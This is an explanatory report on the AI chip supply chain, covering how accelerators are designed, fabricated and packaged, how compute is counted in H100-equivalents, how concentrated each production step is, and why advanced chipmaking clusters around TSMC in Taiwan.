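# Where advanced AI chips are made, whether production will stay concentrated in a few countries, and what that means for AI development

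## How an AI chip is made and what it means for a country to have compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. AI developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, and the resulting processing capacity is called compute. By late 2025 the five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its factories in Taiwan, made nearly all of the most advanced ones.

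Few technologies this important depend so heavily on one company. In response, the United States and several allies restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Whether these policies work and whether the reliance on Taiwan will last depend partly on how companies make chips and partly on what people mean when they say a country "has" compute.

### From design to data centre

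The design of Nvidia's B200, a GPU from the company's Blackwell generation, begins in California with a list of requirements. Engineers turn the list into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert the model into a physical layout. The main suppliers of that software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American. Even with this software, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Google's first and second Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its in-house AI chips, went into service 27 months apart.

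The layout has to suit a particular factory. TSMC gives Nvidia a process design kit, which contains the rules and data for one of its process nodes, and Nvidia's engineers design the chip to follow those rules. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named after a length in nanometres, but in practice the important measure is how densely they pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. TSMC's N3P, a 3-nanometre process, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, roughly twice the density of the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, according to Epoch AI. Because each kit describes one manufacturer's process, Nvidia could not send the same files to another manufacturer if TSMC's factory stopped production.

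Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips but has no factories (fabs) and pays other companies to make them. TSMC is a foundry, which means that it manufactures other companies' designs and doesn't sell chips under its own name. Intel manufactures chips for other companies and also sells its own. Sometimes a third company is involved. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while the American company Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom.

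A fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and use ultraviolet light to project a pattern onto the coating from a photomask, which works rather like a stencil. Developing the coating opens gaps in it. The machines etch away the material under the gaps, wash off the remaining coating, and start on the next layer. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the finest patterns.

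A stray particle can ruin a chip, so chipmaking depends heavily on yield, the share of chips that work. Yield is lower for bigger chips because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with a density of *D* per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area *A* has none is about *e*^(−*DA*). With an average of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 67% of four-square-centimetre chips would have no defects, compared with 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips. Huawei seems to have had this problem. When it moved to the Ascend 950, it reduced each of the two main pieces of silicon in its AI chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch AI thinks it probably did so because SMIC's less mature process would have spoiled too many of the larger ones.

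After fabrication, each wafer is cut into many rectangular pieces called dies. The ones that carry the arithmetic units are called logic dies. A logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a Blackwell GPU has two, joined to work as one.

Logic dies spend much of their time waiting for data, and ordinary memory, which sits elsewhere on the circuit board, can't deliver it fast enough. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and running vertical connections through the silicon. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could make.

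The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main version of it is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The dies and the memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring but no computing circuits. Because the connections are so short, there is room for thousands of them. One Blackwell GPU consists of two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Most people call this whole package "a chip", although engineers also use the word for a bare die.

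Only a small share of what a customer pays for an AI chip goes to the places where it is made. A B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, according to an estimate by You and colleagues, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. Most of the difference goes to Nvidia, the chip's designer, in California.

The finished package must then be built into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro, both American, assemble or sell most of them. Most Blackwell GPUs end up in a rack called the NVL72, which links 72 of them with very fast connections. The last step is installation in a data centre, which can take weeks or months after delivery. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the facility uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a buyer needs a large supply of electricity to use them.

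### Four meanings of "having" compute

A country might be said to have compute because factories there produce the chips, data centres there house them, its companies own them, or its companies use them. A country often meets some of these conditions but not others, though public debate tends to treat them as the same.

An AI chip can be made in one country, run in a second, and be owned and used by companies from two others. Since February 2025, a cloud company called Aolani has been leasing servers in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The servers contain Nvidia's H100 chips, from the generation before Blackwell, which TSMC made in Taiwan. Aolani, which owns them, was founded in Singapore and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands.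 It says that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. American rules barred Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips into China at the time of the report, but Nvidia's position was that the rules deliberately allow clouds outside controlled countries.

Aolani was running about $100 million worth of hardware when the Journal reported that it planned to add 500 Blackwell racks, or about 36,000 B200s, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. It was not entirely clear who would pay, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia may now help Aolani raise some of the money. In September 2026 Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia that it expects to make financing available, with 22,000 more GPUs due in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to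 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that a month later Aolani signed letters of intent that would raise its planned capacity in Malaysia from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580. Letters of intent are much weaker than contracts, so the larger figure is best read as an ambition.

Each party in an arrangement like this controls something different. The Malaysian government can inspect the building or cut its power. Aolani can decline to renew the lease. Taiwan can influence the supply of future chips, but TSMC has no control over chips that are already running. ByteDance can lose its access when a contract ends, but it keeps any models it has trained by then.

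Even a user's nationality can be hard to determine. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that ByteDance also rented 2,304 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British company, and accounted for nearly three-quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), the customer named on the contract was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Anyone relying on that name would have attributed the chips to Singapore.

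In other cases, it is unclear who owns the chips. A data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor has an estimated 473 megawatts of computing equipment. For comparison, OpenAI reported using about 1,900 megawatts in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, the site's entry in a public directory, lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Satellite images can easily show a building of that size, but they can't show who owns the racks inside.

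National statistics on compute differ widely depending on whether they count where chips are made, where they are installed or who owns them. Taiwan is far ahead in production and the United States in installation. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's heaviest users of compute, but they hardly appear in these figures because they rent almost all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

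The same rule leaves out ByteDance's foreign capacity. Those chips were made and installed outside China, and no Chinese company owns them, so they count as Chinese only in a tally of users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched such a tally in September, but it initially covered five developers, all American. Published figures for "China's compute" therefore probably understate what Chinese companies can use, though it is hard to say by how much.

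### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips takes a common unit, because they differ so much in power. One TPU v7, which Google released in late 2025, has about 37 times the rated arithmetic of a TPU v3, an early version of the same product line. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

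An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work. Where a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rating. A TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The conversion can change a comparison substantially. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

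The unit measures the arithmetic speed on a chip's specification sheet and leaves out memory, among other things. Nvidia's H200 and H100 each count as one H100e because they do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which makes it plainly better for running a large model. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, though it moves data in and out of memory about as fast as an H100 does. The official conversion therefore understates the Huawei chip's performance on work limited by memory speed, including much of the work of generating a chatbot's answers.

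H100e also leaves out networking. Each GPU in an NVL72 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack. A fleet of well-connected chips can therefore finish a job much sooner than a poorly connected fleet with the same H100e.

Software is probably the largest cause of the gap between a chip's rated and real performance. H100e figures count Huawei's Ascend chips at their full rated performance, so they overstate what the chips can do in practice. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

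Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate and says they are most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic. They are less reliable for serving users. One of Epoch's newer measures, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips, suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The estimates are also uncertain because companies rarely disclose how many chips they have. The estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% range from about 1.25 to 2.2 million. Tenfold differences between countries or companies are much larger than these uncertainties, but a lead of 20 or 30% may not be real.

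The United States has most of the world's AI compute on its soil, even though the great majority of the chips come from Taiwan. This raises the questions of whether production will stay so concentrated now that several governments want their own fabs, and whether the place of production determines who builds advanced AI. American companies have led in AI without making most of their own chips, but they have never had to do so while unable to buy them.

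## How concentrated each production step is

The word "concentrated" can describe a market that three companies share or one that a single company has to itself. Competition authorities distinguish such cases with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of all suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market and 100 when a hundred suppliers have 1% each. Squaring gives the largest suppliers disproportionate weight. For example, TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips, which alone contributes about 90² = 8,100. If one rival did all the rest, the total would rise only to about 8,200. High-bandwidth memory has three makers, and shares of 57%,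 22% and 21% give an index of 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

Packaging is as concentrated as a market with 1.2 equal-sized suppliers, and memory is as concentrated as one with 2.4. These figures are 10,000 divided by the index. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, roughly the level of five or six equal-sized suppliers.

### The supply chain on one scale

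Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Market researchers, industry bodies and government agencies had already published most of the underlying shares, but in different units, which made the steps hard to compare. These are the main results as of July 2026:

| Step | Suppliers counted | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
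|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Companies | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | Companies | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
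| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that the supply chain is more concentrated closer to the raw inputs, while regulators mostly focus on models and cloud companies at the other end. Regulators can use competition law to block a merger between two cloud companies, but not to create a second maker of EUV machines or break up another country's refining industry.

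The figures vary in quality, and Akimitsu sorts them into four tiers. "Measured" figures come from official statistics or direct counts, such as the US Geological Survey's data on gallium. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something harder to observe, such as the revenue that the cloud score uses in place of installed compute. The scores also tend to be slightly low because Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source names, as if all the others were tiny. These problems are too small to change the large differences in the table, but they make the small ones unreliable. For example, TSMC's 90% is a round number from an industry tracker, and at 93% packaging would score the same as graphite.

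The table has no score for making logic dies because Akimitsu had only a leading share for that step, but a rough score can be calculated from data published by TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). Those three shares give an HHI of about 5,320, and the smaller foundries can add no more than about 90. The score is rising, since TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). This market includes chips of every generation, down to the simple ones in household appliances, and the score for AI chips alone would be much higher.

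Defining a market broadly can hide a monopoly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports an index of only 540 for compute and hardware on the same scale. It maps a network of organisations and puts semiconductors, compute and other hardware in one category, so a company like ASML counts as one supplier among many that make quite different things. A chipmaker that needs an EUV machine can't use a server instead, so Akimitsu's narrower markets are a better guide to where production could stall.

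### Companies and countries

Akimitsu measures concentration among companies for most steps but among countries for the minerals, which accounts for part of the rise in scores. Grouping memory makers by home country would give memory a score of about 6,600, because two of the three makers are South Korean.

The choice matters even more for models. Akimitsu's company score uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many providers. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of OpenRouter's usage, and no other reached 16%. Counting the frontier models each developer released gives an even lower score, about 490 for 2025. Grouping releases by country instead gives 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026. Many companies compete to build these models, but nearly all are in China or the United States. In 2025 Chinese organisations released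 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample, and American ones released 68.

Those 2025 numbers work out to a country score of about 4,100. The further rise in 2026 is uncertain because it is based on only 23 models. A score of 5,539 corresponds to 16 models from one country, six from another and one from a third. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the score would have been about 4,900. Release counts also give every model the same weight, however capable or popular it is. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so although Chinese models accounted for about 66% of its usage in July 2026, their share of all AI use may be very different.

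### Cheap inputs and expensive ones

How much a monopolist can hurt its customers by raising prices depends on how much of their money goes on its product. Suppose a product costs *C* to make and uses *x* units of an input at price *p*. The input's share of the cost is θ = *px*/*C*. If the input's price rises by 1%, the total cost rises by about θ × 1%. Economists express this as an elasticity:

∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = θ

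The manufacturer might respond by using a little less of the input. But this saves almost nothing when the price change is small, because a manufacturer that was already minimising its costs has no easy substitutions left.

A B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. If it contained a dollar's worth of a rare mineral, a tenfold increase in the mineral's price would add $9, or 0.14%, to that cost. But if the manufacturer couldn't get the mineral and had no substitute, it couldn't make the chip at all. Akimitsu therefore argues that a shortage of a cheap input would threaten the AI industry, while a rise in its price would hardly matter.

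Memory grew from roughly half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). At that share, a 30% rise in memory prices would raise the total component cost by about 20%. Nvidia's wide margins would let it absorb that increase better than most companies could.

A material's price and its availability are also more closely linked than the formula suggests, because a shortage raises the price until some buyers give up. AI chip companies would be among the last to do so, since the material costs them very little compared with what they earn from each chip. A shortage of a cheap input therefore threatens them most when it is nearly total, or when a government bars sales to particular countries, as China did when it banned gallium exports to the United States in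 2024.

Losing one country's supply can be costly even in a less concentrated market. Chipmakers use a gas called C4F6 to etch some advanced logic chips and 3D NAND, the memory that stores files in phones and laptops. Worldwide sales of the gas were only about $250 million in 2019, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the American chip industry's trade association (SIA). Japanese suppliers had 40% of the market, Russian ones 25% and South Korean ones 23%, which gives an HHI of about 2,750 by country, less than a third of gallium's. Yet BCG and SIA estimated that losing any one of these sources, worth $60–100 million, could cost NAND makers $10–18 billion in revenue, because a plant that has calibrated its process for C4F6 can't switch to another gas.

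Akimitsu counts three of the minerals as inputs to chips, and China produces 99% of the gallium, 87% of the silicon metal and 79% of the tungsten. An AI chip's logic dies are made of silicon, while gallium is used mainly in more specialised parts, such as power converters and lasers. The other minerals in the table matter more for electricity supply and data centres.

Geology explains little of China's dominance. Akimitsu scored the concentration of reserves (ore that companies could profitably extract at current prices), mining and refining separately. Graphite's score rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for refining, and cobalt, rare earths and copper follow the same pattern. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt, but China, with about 1% of the reserves, refines 79% of it.

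Gallium has no ore of its own. It occurs as a trace in bauxite, and producers extract it while refining the bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Other countries could restart production without opening a mine, but Chinese producers could undercut them again.

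### How much of the most advanced production is in Taiwan

Perhaps the most familiar statistic about chips is that Taiwan makes 92%, or "over 90%", of the most advanced ones. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (April 2026) uses "over 90%", and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* uses "about 90%". Akimitsu lists 92% among 2025 market figures but cites a report from 2021.

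The BCG and SIA report estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make logic chips on nodes below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%. These chips accounted for only 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity at the time. The cut-off also excluded Intel, which was making chips at 10 nanometres but not below.

Later and broader counts give Taiwan a much smaller share. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) repeats the earlier count for BCG and SIA with 2022 data. TrendForce's own series includes figures for 2021 in *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025), for 2023 in Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, and for 2024 in *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024). The OECD's *The chip landscape*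 has the newest capacity data, from September 2025, and draws on a database of individual fabs.

| Year of data | Capacity counted | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Logic below 10 nm | 92% | BCG and SIA |
| 2021 | Advanced nodes | 71% | TrendForce |
| 2022 | Logic below 10 nm | 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 2023 | Foundries, 16/14 nm and newer | 68% | TrendForce, via Evertiq |
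| 2023 | Foundries, EUV-generation nodes | nearly 80% | TrendForce, via Evertiq |
| 2024 | Foundries, 16/14 nm and newer | 66% | TrendForce |
| 2025 | Logic below 20 nm, including companies' own fabs | about 45% | Calculated from OECD data |

Most of the gap between 92% and 71% comes from how each source defines "advanced". TrendForce usually includes the 16/14-nanometre generation, which the United States, South Korea and China all have capacity to make. In its two figures for 2023, restricting the count to newer processes raises Taiwan's share by more than ten points. TrendForce also revises its numbers. In April 2022 it expected Taiwan's share for that year to be 61%, according to Semiconductor Digest, well below its figures for 2021 and 2023. A difference of a few points between two of its releases may therefore mean very little.

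The OECD's definition is the broadest and includes fabs that make chips only for their owners, which TrendForce's foundry figures leave out. Measured in 200-millimetre wafer equivalents, Taiwan can process 1.55 million wafers a month for logic chips below 20 nanometres, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. The OECD counts 48 fabs that make these chips, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which implies a world total of about 3.5 million. Taiwan would then have about 45% of world capacity and the United States about 24%.

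None of these figures is a share of AI chips. TSMC makes the logic dies for the leading AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon on its 3- to 5-nanometre processes, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. A figure above 90% is right for these chips, but it is TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's, because TSMC also has a fab in Arizona. The DW article gives "over 90%" first for Taiwan and then for TSMC.

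Counting only the newest node would also be misleading, because TSMC's share would briefly have been zero. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The 92% figure should no longer be used. For questions about AI, the most useful facts are that TSMC makes nearly all of the leading chips and makes most of them in Taiwan.

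### How easily buyers could replace a supplier

A step can limit production without being the most concentrated. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big American chip designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck, even though it has three suppliers and about half of packaging's HHI. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic dies were less of a problem because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, so they could outbid phone and PC companies for more. Akimitsu's study gives no HHI for electricity, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

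Scoring each step separately also hides overlaps between steps. TSMC both makes logic dies and packages chips in Taiwan, so a single earthquake or power failure there could interrupt both steps.

Spare capacity elsewhere may not help much. A fab for analog or power chips can't make logic chips, and even two processes at the same node are not interchangeable, as the OECD points out. Available data don't consistently show how much capacity each fab has at each node, so it is hard to judge how much production could move. The OECD also counts the wafers a fab can process, not the working chips it produces, which overstates the output of manufacturers with low yields. But it has probably missed some Chinese capacity because Chinese companies have little incentive to disclose it, as *The Chip Landscape* (Kotasthane, 2025) notes.

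EUV machines and gallium have almost the same score, but a second source of gallium would be far easier to create. Alumina refineries could add equipment to recover it, and a study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times the world's current production. An EUV machine, by contrast, has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. According to BCG and SIA, research on the technology began in the 1980s, and ASML spent $8 billion getting it into commercial fabs. A fab that runs out of an essential gas has to stop, but losing ASML would take longer to affect production because its existing machines would keep running while spare parts and servicing lasted.

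In 2021, BCG and SIA estimated that building enough capacity elsewhere to replace all of Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. The cost is probably higher today because that estimate predates the boom in AI chips.

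## Why advanced chipmaking gathers in so few places

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made chips on the most advanced node. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now sell chips of the 2-nanometre generation. Most of the others stopped because each node cost more than the last and their sales were too small to pay for the next one. GlobalFoundries, once the manufacturing arm of AMD, gave up on its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and AMD took those orders to TSMC.

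Rising costs explain why so few companies are left, but they don't fully explain why TSMC is so far ahead of the other two or why it still makes most of its chips in Taiwan.

### The cost of each new node

A new fab costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). Most of the money goes on machines, which the owner has to pay for whether or not they are in use. If a $20 billion fab processes 40,000 wafers a month at full capacity and its owner spreads the cost over five years, the fab adds about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer. At half capacity, it adds about $16,700.

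The cost of developing a process doesn't depend on how many wafers a company sells. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC spent about $3.1 billion, or 7.8% of its $40.2 billion revenue, on research, sales and administration, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Intel's foundry division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Spending $3.1 billion would have taken about 70% of the division's revenue in an average quarter. Only $307 million of its 2025 revenue came from customers outside Intel.

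TSMC has spent nearly $240 billion on capacity over ten years and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. It can pay for this out of its earnings. In the second quarter, its operations generated NT$783 billion in cash, and it spent NT$496 billion on buildings and equipment.

Older processes supply much of that cash. TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes, in mass production since 2018 and 2020, still brought in 38% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 3-nanometre process also shares 85–90% of its tools with the 5-nanometre one, so TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production to relieve a shortage.

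A new process, by contrast, lowers profits at first. TSMC expected its 2-nanometre process to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of 2026. 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* reports that in the third quarter the process grew from 3% to 8% of wafer sales and the company's overall margin slipped from 67.7% to 66.4%. TSMC can easily absorb such a dip because its older fabs cover the start-up costs. A company that entered the business at 2 nanometres would have the same costs but no older fabs to cover them.

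A newcomer would also have to commit its money long before it knew the demand. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Even TSMC finds demand hard to predict, and a newcomer would have fewer customers to ask. Wei told analysts that customers' forecasts add up to more than the true demand, so TSMC checks how far along their data centres are.

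### How volume improves yield

The earlier formula for yield, *Y* = exp(−*AD*), shows how much a producer gains from a cleaner process. Manufacturers rarely publish their defect densities (*D*), so the two in this table are illustrative. The areas (*A*) are for the main dies in Huawei's newer and older AI chips.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 4 cm² die | Yield of a 6.65 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 26% |
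| 0.05 | 82% | 72% |

A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies. About 57 of them work at the lower defect density, and about 21 at the higher one. If processing a wafer costs $20,000 in both cases, a working die costs about $350 from the cleaner fab and $950 from the other. The cleaner fab's advantage grows with die size. It gets 1.8 times as many working dies at 4 square centimetres, 2.7 times as many at 6.65, and 3.3 times as many at 8, which is close to the largest size the machines can print. AI chips are among the largest chips made, so a high defect density is a bigger handicap in making them than in making phone chips.

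The formula exaggerates the handicap somewhat. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. Engineers often allow for this with a second formula:

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/α)^(−α)

A smaller α means that defects cluster more. With α = 2, the yield of the larger die at 0.2 defects per square centimetre rises from 26% to 36%, and the cleaner fab's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.7 to about 2. Designers also include spare circuits. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell many dies that have a defect or two.

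Defect density falls as engineers trace faults to particular machines and settings, which takes many wafers. If a fault ruins one wafer in 5,000 and engineers need 20 cases to find the cause, they must process 100,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 2-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Intel's main fab for its competing process can handle about 40,000 when fully equipped. At those rates, TSMC would collect 20 cases in about five weeks and Intel in two and a half months.

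TSMC can gain further by sharing what it learns among its fabs. It is starting 2-nanometre production at five of them within a year, using the same recipes and tool settings in each so that engineers can apply a fix from one fab in the others. Tom's Hardware infers that this reduces defects faster. That is plausible, but the inference is based on TSMC's description of its system rather than on defect data.

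Better evidence that volume lowers costs comes from memory chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of them sold between 1974 and 1992, and estimated that production costs fell by about 20% each time a company doubled its cumulative output. At that rate, a company that has made four times as many chips as its rival has 36% lower costs. Companies also learned about three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip a competitor made.

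These results describe a loop in which the company with the most orders learns fastest, its costs fall below its rivals', and it can use the savings to win more orders. TSMC has mostly kept the savings as profit and spent them on the next node, rather than cutting prices as in the textbook version. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers who use TSMC and other foundries expect to pay 10% to more than 20% more for wafers in 2027. TSMC's customers stay because a cheaper wafer may not save them money if fewer of its chips work, and because rivals have little proven capacity.

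Irwin and Klenow also found that what a company learned from making one generation of memory chips helped it little with the next. If the same is true of logic chips, the leader loses part of its advantage at every new node, and rivals get a chance to catch up. TSMC probably keeps more of its advantage than memory makers could in the 1980s because it reuses machines and staff, though nobody outside the company can measure how much.

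### Why TSMC's neighbours matter

A fab runs day and night. On the assumptions used above, a $20 billion fab costs its owner about $11 million a day even if it produces nothing, so when a machine breaks down, the owner wants the spare part and the supplier's engineer at once. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) quotes a senior TSMC executive as saying that the company can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour. Most of its main suppliers have factories there. The science park at Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters and research centre, houses at least 189 chip companies. No two TSMC fabs in Taiwan are more than three hours apart by car.

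TSMC's workforce is also concentrated in Taiwan, where 87% of its more than 83,000 employees work. The company has helped set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities to train more workers. Taiwan sets deadlines for officials to decide on some permits, and a fab there gets its permits in about half the time it would need in the United States.

In 1996, TSMC and three of its customers founded WaferTech, a joint venture in the American state of Washington. Its fab took four years to run normally. Even then, its profit margin was 20–25% lower than that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs on identical products. Because the company and the products were the same, this is unusually direct evidence that location matters. But WaferTech was a single, stand-alone fab, so part of the gap may have come from its small scale. TSMC's much larger site in Arizona, where costs are also higher than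 in Taiwan, should be a better test.

Clusters help explain why TSMC stays in Taiwan, but not why Taiwan is ahead of everywhere else. Samsung has a dense network of suppliers too, south of Seoul, and Intel has had one in Oregon for decades.

### Customers who commit years ahead

Buyers of AI chips now reserve capacity long before they need it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Nvidia's supply-related commitments had risen from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in one quarter. The company was securing inventory and capacity for demand "beyond the next several quarters", according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. By November its commitments had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), though that total may include items that the earlier figures leave out.

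Supply-chain sources told Han (2026, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*) that the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix have committed about 70% of their capacity to long-term agreements and Micron about 60%, and that such agreements now run for five years instead of three. Samsung has signed five-year deals with five large data-centre customers and is close to signing with five more, according to Wang (2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). The advance payments Samsung holds grew by 70% in the first half of the year (Wang, 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*).

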